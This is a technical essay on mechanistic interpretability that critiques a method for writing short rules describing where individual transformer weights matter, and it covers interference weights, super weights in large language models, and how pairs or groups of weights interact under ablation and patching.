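A fairer test would evaluate each weight on enough text to reach the same standard error, or compare sparse and dense weights whose scores are equally noisy. Using KL to score the rules would also help, because it is less noisy.

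None of this makes the dense rates wrong as a measure of what the method achieves now. If a model's computation is spread across many weak weights, explaining them one at a time is impractical even if each has a rule. Drori's dense model probably has no more MLP weights than the sparse one, so any shortage of strong weights probably isn't due simply to having more weights to share the computation.

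### Other differences between the models

Zero activations may also contribute to the gap, alongside zero weights. The Gao model sets to zero about three quarters of the values that an MLP reads, and Drori's sparse model has a similar limit, but Pythia has none. A weight has no effect where the channel it reads from is zero. Because of this limit alone, an average weight in the sparse models acts at only about a quarter of all positions, so a short rule has fewer positions to cover.

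Sparse activations can make a model easier to interpret without any limit on its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on stories and let only a few neurons per layer be active at a time, at most 8 of 8,192 in their main model. They had another language model describe 100 neurons and then use each description to tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 66.7% for an equally wide dense model, and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss as the sparse one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

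Their activation limit is far stricter than the one in the weight-sparse models, and they tested neurons rather than weights. Still, they have released 35 models with a range of widths and activation limits. Running the weight test on those models would show how much sparse activations contribute when the weights are dense. It may be impossible to completely separate the effects of sparse weights and sparse activations, because Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights by themselves lead to sparser activity in the residual stream.

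The two Drori models may also differ in ability. Gao and colleagues compared circuits between models with the same loss, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a loss for the sparse model (2.98 nats) and not for the dense one. If the dense model predicts stories better, some of its weights may be hard to describe because it has learned subtler patterns.

Comparisons across the other models are even less controlled. The Gao model's higher rate than Drori's sparse model may be due to the language rather than the training, because Python's keywords and strict punctuation suit rules about single tokens. There is also only one model of each kind, so we don't know how much these rates would vary between models trained in the same way.

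### Changing the threshold or the describing model

The four models rank in the same order at every number of candidate rules and every passing score. This consistency doesn't address the problem of weak weights, because noisy scores would put the dense models at a disadvantage at any setting.

The actual percentages are less stable, especially when a different language model writes the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test on the same weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o in place of Gemini 3 Flash. At a threshold of 0.75, the pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, which is twice the Gao model's robust rate. Rules from stronger models passed more often. They don't report robust rates for each of these models, so some of the difference may come from rules that passed by luck.

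Some weights evidently have a rule that one language model finds and another misses. The pass rate therefore depends on the describing model as well as the transformer, and a weight may fail only because its description was poor. All four describing models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well find rules for more weights, at least among those with measurable effects.

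## What the descriptions say, and what they cannot express

Two weights can pass the test with rules of very different quality. The rule for $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$ in the Gao model is true at "import" and "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The two words have a clear connection, since Python uses both in statements that load a module. A first-layer weight in Pythia-70m passes with a recovery of 79% and an inverse of 19%. Its rule is true at a backslash, an opening brace, a full stop, a double quotation mark or a comma. The describing model labelled this list "technical and structured delimiters", but three of the five are ordinary English punctuation, and about a fifth of the weight's effect lies outside the list.

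Most rules have the same form as these two. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that a lookup of the current token is the most common kind of rule in all four models. A smaller share check a neighbouring token, and few reach beyond two or three adjacent tokens. Some lookups are clear, such as "the token is a digit". Another matches the fragments "th", "ode" and "b". A computer can check that rule, but the rule doesn't explain why the three fragments belong together.

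The median rule is 162 to 229 characters long, depending on the model. Pythia's rules are the longest, so more elaborate descriptions don't explain the sparse models' higher pass rates. The "import" rule is unusually simple, at about 80 characters as printed. Three quarters of the rules for the same model have at least 143.

### A neuron's inputs, one by one

The Gao model has a neuron that is active mostly on numbers, so its natural label is "digits". It has nine nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each. Some weights matter at one-digit tokens, some at two-digit tokens and some at three-digit tokens, while others have more general rules. A token may be only part of a number, because the model's vocabulary has just 2,048 tokens and long numbers have to be split.

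These rules let us make predictions that the label doesn't. For example, zeroing one of the two-digit weights should change predictions at "42" but not at "427". The rules also show which distinctions the neuron can make. It adds its inputs into a single number, so later layers can recover the number of digits only if the different kinds of token produce different totals.

It is less clear how much of this information is about the weights themselves. If a channel is nonzero only at two-digit tokens, every weight that reads from it will have a rule limited to two-digit tokens, whichever neuron the weight feeds. The rule may therefore describe the channel rather than the weight.

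One could check this by comparing each weight's rule with labels for the channel and neuron it connects. Lin and colleagues have published automatic labels for both in the sparse Python model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also run Weightpedia, a public website with visualisations of individual weights from this model. They have looked at text that activates a weight's channel and neuron, but they don't report how often the weight's rule adds anything to the two labels.

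The speech-verb neuron in Drori's sparse model is more complicated, because some of its inputs conflict with its label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the 20 weights they analysed into five groups.

| Group | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-verb activators | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "called", "wondered", "shouted" |
| Mental-verb suppressors | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood", "thanks" |
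| Modal-verb suppressor | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation gates | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Specific-token gates | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The groups add detail that the label "speech verbs" leaves out, but some of the evidence is weak. The modal-verb suppressor has a recovery of only 0.27, so it fails the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim defend rules that fail by noting that they fit the roles of other weights in the same group, but this weight is the only one in its group.

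The descriptions' explanation of the neuron's most negative inputs is also doubtful. The total input averages −2.0 and falls to between −6.4 and −7.2 at words such as "is" and "are". The descriptions attribute much of this to the punctuation gates, because in these stories "is" and "are" tend to come a token or two after a comma or full stop. However, the neuron is in the second of two layers, and no attention follows it. A weight that matters at a comma therefore affects predictions through the neuron's value at that comma, and this value can't lower the neuron's input at a later word.

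A punctuation channel could stay active for a few tokens and also lower the neuron's input at "is", but ablation would hardly reveal it because the neuron is off there. Its activation function is GELU, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is close to zero for very negative inputs. An input of −5 gives an output of about −10⁻⁶, and an input of −7 gives about −10⁻¹¹, so removing a weight that lowers the input from −5 to −7 would have practically no effect on the predictions.

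The other 66 of the neuron's 86 input weights, each below the noise floor on its own, could still matter together. If each lowered the input by 0.03, together they would lower it by about 2, which could decide whether the neuron is on or off. Zeroing all 66 at once would test this, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report no such experiment. The five groups describe the neuron's strongest inputs and leave out more than three quarters of its weights. The label "speech verbs" is vaguer, but it is based on the neuron's activation, which depends on all 86 weights.

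### The string-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues found a circuit that closes the string in a line such as `print("hello` in two steps. In the first step, the first-layer MLP uses the opening token, a bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark, to set two residual channels. One channel is positive for either mark and shows that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

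In the second step, an attention head at a later position uses the first channel to find the opening token and copies the value of the second channel. The sign of that value determines which quotation mark the model predicts. On general Python text, one channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Later layers can therefore use this single value to detect whether a position is inside a string. Gao and colleagues chose this channel because it was especially clear.

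Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the input weights of two neurons in this circuit. Neuron 863 responds to double quotation marks and neuron 2790 to single ones.

| Weight | Description of the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ | inside a string that follows an equals sign | 0.99 |
| $W_{\text{in}}[864, 863]$ | after a colon, or at a double mark | 1.00 |
| $W_{\text{in}}[463, 863]$ | a double mark after a line break or colon, or in a docstring | 1.00 |
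| $W_{\text{in}}[294, 863]$ | inside a double-quoted span | 0.00 |
| $W_{\text{in}}[205, 2790]$ | at a single mark, or at a closing bracket after one | 0.98 |
| $W_{\text{in}}[180, 2790]$ | the token contains a single mark | 0.93 |
| $W_{\text{in}}[316, 2790]$ | a single-quoted item in a list | 0.34 |

One of the two perfect scores belongs to a weight whose ΔCE is at the noise floor, so that score means little. One of the two failed rules describes being inside a string, and the other describes being inside a list. Most of the successful rules describe the quotation mark itself or the token before it, but the rule for $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ describes the inside of a string, like one of the failed rules.

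The weight that makes a closing quotation mark less likely inside an open string shows most clearly how much the result depends on what the rules can inspect. Its best score rose from −0.98 to 0.83 once rules could look back eight tokens.

The negative score means that the best rule limited to the current token selected the wrong positions. If effects at different positions add up, restoring the weight only at those positions made the model worse than removing the weight entirely, by 98% of the weight's overall benefit. Restoring it everywhere else instead would then have given a recovery of 1.98.

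So the opposite rule would have scored 1.98. If the failed rule selected quotation marks, which seems likely, its opposite is "the token is not a quotation mark". That rule also uses only the current token, but it is true at more than half of all positions, so the coverage cap excludes it. The current token therefore carries information about where this weight helps, but not enough for a rule that is both narrow and accurate.

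Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the weight is interpretable only if the rules can refer to earlier text. The weight is the same in both tests, so a finding of "not interpretable" partly reflects what the rule language can express.

### What token rules leave out

The model's small vocabulary splits "Copyright" into four tokens, so an eight-token window may hold only two or three words. When a string is longer than the window, its opening quotation mark is out of view, and a rule can't reliably determine whether the next quotation mark opens a string or closes one.

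Rules written in Python could avoid this limit. Each rule is a function that receives a list of tokens and a position, so it could count the quotation marks since the start of the line and check whether the number is odd, or track nested brackets with a similar count. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no rules that track such state. The describing model's input included only eight tokens on either side of each position, which gave it little basis for writing such rules. Giving it whole lines of code would be an easy way to find out how many failures come from the short window.

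Meaning and syntax are harder for a rule to capture. A rule can list the members of a small category, such as verbs of speech, but it can't list every phrase that refers to a person. Recognising the subject of a sentence requires a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that future rules could use one.

Another option is a language with built-in terms for meaning. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe features with patterns made of exact strings, all forms of a word, or categories such as colours. A pattern can also require a context, so that "colour in a political context" matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". They tested this language on features found in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B by sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler parts. The patterns were about as accurate as descriptions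 in ordinary English and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two English-language methods.

Features in later layers needed longer and more abstract patterns. If the same is true of weights, rules about tokens should fail more often in later layers, even for weights with a clear function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from all the MLP layers but don't report pass rates for each layer. Unlike a Python function, the richer language relies on a language model to judge whether a piece of text fits a pattern, and Boggust and colleagues found that the model sometimes misunderstood the notation.

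A yes-or-no rule cannot express how strongly a weight acts. Gao and colleagues found a channel whose value depends on whether a position is outside a list, inside one, or inside a list within a list. The rule "inside a list" might pass the test for a weight that reads this channel, because the test restores the weight's actual contribution, including its strength. But the rule omits the difference in strength, which the model uses to decide whether to close one list or two.

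### Are the pass rates a lower bound?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe their pass rates as "a lower bound on what the method could in principle find", which is partly right. Adding kinds of rule can't lower a weight's best possible score on the text used to choose the rule, and some weights that fail now would probably pass with a rule about meaning or open brackets. But extra rules also make it easier to fit weights that have no simple function.

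At the extreme, a rule could run the model with and without the weight and be true wherever the KL is large. This rule would pass, even on fresh text, for nearly any weight whose measurable effect is confined to less than half of all positions, in sparse and dense models alike. But it wouldn't explain what the weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim propose letting rules use learned probes (classifiers trained on a model's internal values), which is a step in this direction. A probe that detects when channel 207 is active would be very useful for predicting where $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ matters, but we would still have to explain the channel.

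Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result about claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. Testing such a claim requires a map from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. If the map can be any function, every network can be matched to every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they matched untrained language models to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. When they swapped internal values between inputs, the output changed as it would under the algorithm in 100% of cases, even though the models couldn't do the task.

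Weight rules are much simpler than these maps and have to work on fresh text, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it does show why the complexity of an explanation has to be limited. Sutter and colleagues also found that a perfect match required less complex maps as training progressed. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a similar pattern for circuits. A search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, and one of about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Finding a circuit was therefore weak evidence by itself, but its size helped distinguish the real task from the nonsense one.

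One way to limit weight rules is to count the bits needed to write them down. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so "import or from" takes about 22. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its list of five delimiters takes about 78 bits. A table with a yes or no for every token in the smaller vocabulary takes 2,048 bits, and it could fit any weight whose effect depends only on the current token, even if the selected tokens had nothing in common. The current test limits coverage but doesn't penalise length. The rules are still short, with a median of at most four lines in every model.

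Even a short rule can score misleadingly well if it can use the next token. In the earlier example, a calibrated weight makes "the" more likely. A rule that is true whenever the next token is "the" would have a recovery of about 2.7, because it includes the large gains where "the" follows and excludes the small losses everywhere else. Its coverage would be low, and it would score just as well on fresh text. But the rule describes where the weight's prediction turned out to be right, and the weight also acts at many other positions.

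Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe one of their rules as checking whether the next token is a word ending such as "-ing", but the code they print for it checks the current token. They don't mention a ban on rules that look ahead, and the describing model is given the tokens that follow. Such a ban would lose little, since the model being explained doesn't have access to those tokens when it makes its prediction.

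Researchers could test any richer language by also running the whole procedure on an untrained model. An untrained model's weights affect its predictions but have no learned function, so its pass rate would show how easily the language fits weights when there is nothing to explain.

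## Weights that only add noise, and weights that matter everywhere

A trained model can also contain weights that change its predictions but have no function, even though a short rule may describe their effects perfectly. A few other weights affect nearly every prediction, so the only accurate rule for them is "everywhere".

### Connections that arise by accident

Useless connections arise when a model represents many things in few dimensions. Suppose a model has to learn that token A is followed by token a, B by b, and so on through E and e, but its residual stream has only two dimensions. It can give each pair its own direction in the plane, with the five directions evenly spaced. When the model reads A, it adds a vector in that pair's direction to the stream. Each possible next token then gets a higher score the further the stream points in its pair's direction.

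The virtual weight from A to a next token is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the lengths multiply to 10, token A has these five connections:

| Connection from A to | Virtual weight | Change in loss after A if we remove it |
|---|---|---|
| a, the right next token | 10 | +3.80 |
| b or e | 3.1 | −0.00095 |
| c or d | −8.1 | +0.00005 |

Only the first connection is useful. The others exist because five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles. The connection to b does slight harm by giving b a probability of about 0.1% that it shouldn't have. The connection to c is more than twice as large but has almost no effect, because c would be very unlikely even without it.

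Training can't remove only the connection from A to b. The model's 25 virtual weights come from only 20 numbers, two for each of ten arrows, and turning A's arrow away from b would also change A's other connections.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights in a small network that has to reproduce 100 features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a second design, where the useful weights varied in strength, they overlapped in size with the interference weights, so ignoring small weights would not have separated the two. They describe these results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

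### "IN" and "utions"

Turner and colleagues found interference weights in an actual language model, their one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret. The features don't reproduce the MLP's output exactly, so the researchers added the remaining error back without analysing it. The model's 331 million virtual weights link tokens, positions, these features and the logits.

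The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a next token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" so much that this weight hardly changes the prediction. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful because it makes "utions" more likely.

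The logits are the sum of three contributions, which come directly from the current input, from attention and from the MLP. Their highest-scoring tokens are " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size gives a more sensible list, with "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case endings. Size isn't always misleading, though. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to pieces of Arabic script, which are ineffective and harmful.

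Effectiveness separates helpful weights from harmful ones better than size does, but not completely. In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective were all helpful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful weights.

### Removing the noise doesn't leave a readable model

If most virtual weights are noise, it might be possible to delete them and interpret the rest. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But when they kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, the loss was much higher.

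They also measured the average helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights. Of these, 47.6% were helpful, 12.7% had no effect at all, and about 40% were harmful. Some of the averages are too close to zero for us to be sure of their sign.

In this sample, the helpful weights' total effect on the loss was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. If the effects added up, all the harmful weights in the model would together raise the loss by about 0.5 nats per token. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because measurement error makes some useless weights look harmful.

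About 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.4% of 331 million is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. That many might be acceptable if each were easy to understand, but nobody has shown that they are.

Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering weights is not enough, and they suspect that ranking them better wouldn't help much. They think researchers need a better basis, meaning different units for describing the model. For example, if the model treats all French words alike in some respect, one connection from "French" could replace thousands of connections from individual words. They haven't found such a basis. Their evidence also comes from a single tiny model, so the percentages may be quite different in other models.

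### From virtual weights back to original ones

Turner and colleagues point out that removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. In their model, an entry of the unembedding matrix contributes to all 29,696 virtual weights that end at its logit. Of these, 25,600 start from 5,120 tokens and positions, each connected to the logit directly and through each of four attention heads, and the other 4,096 start from features. Zeroing the entry slightly changes all of these connections, both useful and accidental, so the positions where the entry matters probably have no short description.

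An original weight is less likely to be harmful than a virtual one, because training can adjust it separately. For example, if a weight feeds one logit and all other weights stay fixed, the average loss is a convex function of that weight, so any local minimum is also a global one. Once training has reached the minimum, setting the weight to zero can't lower the average loss on the training text, so the weight can't be harmful on average there.

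Weights deeper in the model have no such guarantee. Even a weight that feeds a logit can be harmful if training stopped early or if the test text differs from the training text, as it does for the sparse Python model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ignore the sign of ΔCE, so their results don't show how many of the weights they studied are harmful.

### A true rule for a useless weight

Their test can't distinguish a helpful weight from a harmful one either. Recovery is a ratio of two effects, and when both are negative, the signs cancel. Suppose removing a weight lowers the loss by 0.98 nats at one word and by a total of 0.02 nats everywhere else. A rule that picks out that word has a recovery of 0.98, the same as if removing the weight had raised the loss by those amounts.

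The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" would get a perfect score if we had enough text to measure its tiny effect. It acts only when the current token is "IN", so the rule "the current token is IN" has a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and low coverage. The same is true of every virtual weight that connects the current token directly to a logit, provided it has any effect on the average loss. The model has almost 17 million of these, and the test would pass both the accidental and the useful ones.

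An accurate rule for a harmful weight is still useful, because explaining why the model gave "utions" a slightly higher probability requires knowing about this weight. The weight might also matter more on unusual text, where other parts of the model may not push "utions" down. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

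But the rule describes only the weight's effects, since the weight has no purpose. To explain why the weight is so large, we have to look at other connections. The direction for "IN" presumably overlaps with the directions for tokens that really do come before "utions", as A's direction overlaps with B's in the pentagon. No description of the positions where the weight matters would reveal this, so even a clear rule describes a harmful weight without explaining it.

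Reporting the sign of ΔCE next to each rule would at least warn readers about such weights. Training a second model could also help with virtual weights between tokens, because accidental connections should differ from one model to the next. This doesn't work for original weights, because the numbering of channels and neurons is arbitrary, so $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$ has no obvious counterpart in a second model.

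### One weight that a whole model depends on

At the other extreme, some large models need one particular weight to work properly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters. They compared removing this weight with removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them even larger.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
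|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| Without the super weight, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

On Wikipedia text, removing the super weight raises the average loss by 5.4 nats. The strongest weights in the four models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested have a ΔCE of around 10⁻³ nats, which is thousands of times smaller.

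Without its super weight, Llama-7B produces gibberish and overestimates the probability of the most common tokens. "The" becomes about twice as likely, a full stop five times as likely and a comma ten times as likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

### How one weight affects every prediction

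The super weight is an entry of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the third layer that connects neuron 7003 to residual channel 3968. At one token, usually the first in the text, this neuron is already strongly active, and the weight amplifies that activity into a massive activation. Massive activations are extreme, nearly constant entries in the residual stream, and Meta's later LLaMA2-7B also has them. The stream carries the activation through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the massive activation shrank by 75%.

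An extreme value at the first token can influence later predictions because later tokens attend to it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works. Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales the residual stream at every position to a standard length. If one or a few channels are thousands of times larger than the rest, rescaling leaves the other channels almost zero, and the block receives almost the same input at that position for any text. The token then acts like an extra set of fixed parameters.

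Attention heads use this constant input. A head has to distribute all its attention, even when no token has anything useful for it. Many heads put the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tests the connection in LLaMA3 8B by removing the MLP's output only at the first token, in the layer where the massive activation begins. The massive activation didn't form, and the attention sinks disappeared at every depth. The sinks seem to be useful up to a point. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing them completely made a model perform worse, but weakening them moderately made it perform better.

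### Why "everywhere" fails the test

A super weight changes predictions at nearly every position, so the obvious rule, "everywhere", would be true. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test still rejects it, because the test caps how much of the text a rule can cover. If the weight's effects are spread evenly over the text, narrower rules fail too, because even a rule at the cap recovers only about half of the total effect.

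The super weight would therefore count as uninterpretable, even though it is one of the best-understood weights in any large model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite it as a rare exception among single weights in dense models, which are usually hard to interpret.

The weight changes predictions everywhere, and the last row of the table suggests that these changes do not come mostly from its effect at the first token. A rule that is true only at that token, which would have very low coverage, would therefore probably not pass. Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears, which is close to restoring the weight at the first token alone. This regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. It reversed only about 10% of the increase in average loss, the measure that recovery uses, on either kind of text.

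Much of the damage must therefore come from something else. Yu and colleagues note that the weight also writes to the same channel at every other token, and these smaller contributions may matter too. Their experiment doesn't separate contributions by token, so we don't know which positions would account for the rest of the damage.

A better explanation of the super weight is that it helps supply a large constant that the rest of the model depends on. This fits the earlier finding that LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations only as constants. The explanation describes what the weight does instead of where it matters, but it is incomplete, because restoring the activation undid so little of the damage.

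Language models also don't need the constant in general, so a super weight is indispensable only to the model that learned to rely on it during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changes to a model's design can suppress either the massive activations or the attention sinks without making its predictions worse.

### How common super weights are

Yu and colleagues found super weights in all the models they list, usually no more than three per model and at most six, in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. To identify super weights, they find the layer where an extreme value first appears in the MLP's output and look for a neuron with an extreme activation in that layer.

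In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-1B, an open model with two super weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13 to 47,951. The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in each of 1,000 text samples.

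In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant matrices and saw no effect. This doesn't show that the phenomenon is absent from some models, although they take it as evidence of that. Yu and colleagues had already found that the super weight need not be the largest, and nobody searched these five models for activation spikes. The result does confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in large models too.

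Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve OLMo-1B's answers to multiple-choice questions by training only its largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the rate for guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights from the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once. Changing a few crucial weights while everything else stays fixed seems to leave them mismatched with the rest of the model.

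Models with a different design may have fewer super weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in four such models. All four had candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when he zeroed them. Its three super weights are in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as crucial. Removing them also reduced the attention on the first token, as expected if super weights help create attention sinks. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's training lets its experts specialise more, but he didn't test this.

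Which channels carry the massive activation depends largely on the random seed used in training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their seed, and found no overlap among the three largest channels at the sink token. In the version they followed through training, these channels had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a smaller model of their own, the top three channels were the same on ten unrelated texts. So once the channels have settled, they don't depend on the input, but a super weight's coordinates in one model don't help locate one in another.

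### Repairing the damage with other weights

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B raises the question of whether a super weight's function depends on that particular weight. An independent researcher zeroed one of the model's two super weights, which connects neuron 1710 to residual channel 1764. On a small sample of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. He then froze the model and trained a correction to the weights that write to channel 1764 in that layer, using the original model's predictions as the target. After 400 short training steps on a laptop, perplexity fell to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in loss.

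The correction changed many weights rather than just restoring the missing one, and it worked much less well when he kept only its 16 largest entries. This suggests that the model needs a certain value in channel 1764 and that other neurons can help supply it. If so, the weight was crucial because of how this model happened to produce that value, and a description of the weight alone would leave that out.

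The evidence for this is limited to one run on one model, with little text. The researcher didn't try repairing the damage through a different channel for comparison. He also left in place the second super weight, which writes to the same channel from neuron 8041, so the repair may work partly by enlarging that weight. He doesn't report whether the massive activation came back.

He also looked at the tokens where removing the weight changed the predictions most. Many were about sea life, including "American lobster", "crab" and "molluscs", and he tentatively proposed that the weight serves a "marine" feature. A simpler explanation is that his small sample included an article about lobsters. When a weight matters everywhere, the positions with the largest KL may reflect only what the text is about, and a language model asked to describe them could make the same mistake. Testing the rule on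 new text should reveal the mistake.

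## Weights that act together, and larger units of explanation

Removing a single weight shows its effect only when all the other weights are in place. This can miss ways that two weights depend on each other, as two toy networks with one neuron each can show.

In both networks, the neuron reads two residual channels, *a* and *b*, which are 1 inside an open string and 0 everywhere else. The neuron lowers the logit of the closing quotation mark by its activation *n*. The networks differ only in the sign of one weight:

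$$\text{backup: } n = \text{ReLU}(5 - 5a - 5b), \qquad \text{cancelling: } n = \text{ReLU}(5 + 5a - 5b).$$

Inside a string, the backup neuron's input is −5, so the neuron is off. If we remove either weight, the input rises to 0 and the neuron stays off. If we remove both, the input rises to 5 and the quotation mark's logit falls by 5.

In the cancelling network, the two weights offset each other and *n* is 5. Removing the first weight turns the neuron off, and removing the second raises *n* to 10. Removing both leaves *n* at 5.

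Suppose each intact model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.5 inside strings and is calibrated there. Moving the logit by 5 in either direction then raises the average loss inside strings by 1.81 nats.

| Network | First weight removed | Second weight removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | +1.81 |
| Cancelling | +1.81 | +1.81 | 0 |

The test for single weights gives misleading results for both networks. In the backup network, removing either weight alone changes no predictions, so there are no positions to describe. In the cancelling network, the rule "inside a string" gets a perfect score for each weight, although removing both weights together would not change the model's behavior.

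Explanations of single weights therefore may not add up to an explanation of the model. A network with *n* weights has $2^n$ versions, one for each set of weights we could remove, and removing one weight at a time tests only *n* of them plus the original. Even testing every pair is impractical, since Drori's sparse model has about 34 billion pairs of MLP weights if the earlier estimate of 262,144 nonzero MLP weights is right.

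Perfect cancellation wastes two weights, so a limit on nonzero weights should discourage it. But partial cancellation can be useful. Suppose channel *b* in the cancelling network is off inside docstrings, the strings that document Python functions. The pair then has a joint effect only in docstrings. Removing the first weight alone changes predictions inside every string, and removing the second alone changes them inside every string except docstrings. Both single-weight rules are accurate, but neither shows that the pair's joint effect is limited to docstrings.

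### When many small effects add up

Backup of this kind depends on a threshold, which here comes from ReLU. Without one, there is a limit to how much two weights can hide. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the changes in the logits from removing each weight, and suppose they simply add when we remove both. For small changes, the quadratic estimate of KL from earlier gives

$$D_{12} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(c_1+c_2)^T F (c_1+c_2) = D_1 + D_2 + c_1^T F c_2.$$

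The last term, the interaction, lies between $-2\sqrt{D_1 D_2}$ and $2\sqrt{D_1 D_2}$. If the two weights have equal effects, however small, these cancel completely at the lower end, while at the upper end removing both weights has four times the effect of removing one. If neither weight has any effect alone, removing both has no effect either.

The limit is much looser for larger groups. If *k* weights all move the logits in the same way, removing them together has $k^2$ times the effect of removing one. The speech-verb neuron had 66 input weights with effects below the noise floor of 10⁻⁶ nats, so someone who ablated them one at a time would discard them all. If each caused a KL of just under 10⁻⁶ nats at the same position, removing all 66 together could cause a KL of up to 0.0044 nats.

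### Patching and ablation can disagree

Another way to test a part is patching, which copies the part's value from a run on one text (the donor) into a run on another (the receiver). Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out how patching and ablation can disagree in a simplified model. In the model, a decision depends on the sign of a score, which is the sum of contributions from separate components. If a component contributes *d* to the donor's score and *r* to the receiver's, patching changes the receiver's score by *d* − *r*, while ablation changes it by −*r*.

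Suppose three components each contribute 1 to the donor's score and −0.5 to the receiver's, and both scores include a constant of 0.5. The donor's score is then 3.5 and the receiver's is −1. Patching any one component raises the receiver's score to 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating any one raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. This happens because the components are redundant, even though none of them changes its contribution to compensate when another is ablated.

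The opposite happens when a component contributes the same amount on both texts. Patching the component then has no effect, but ablating it removes its whole contribution. Zero ablation does the same to a weight whose input channel is nearly constant.

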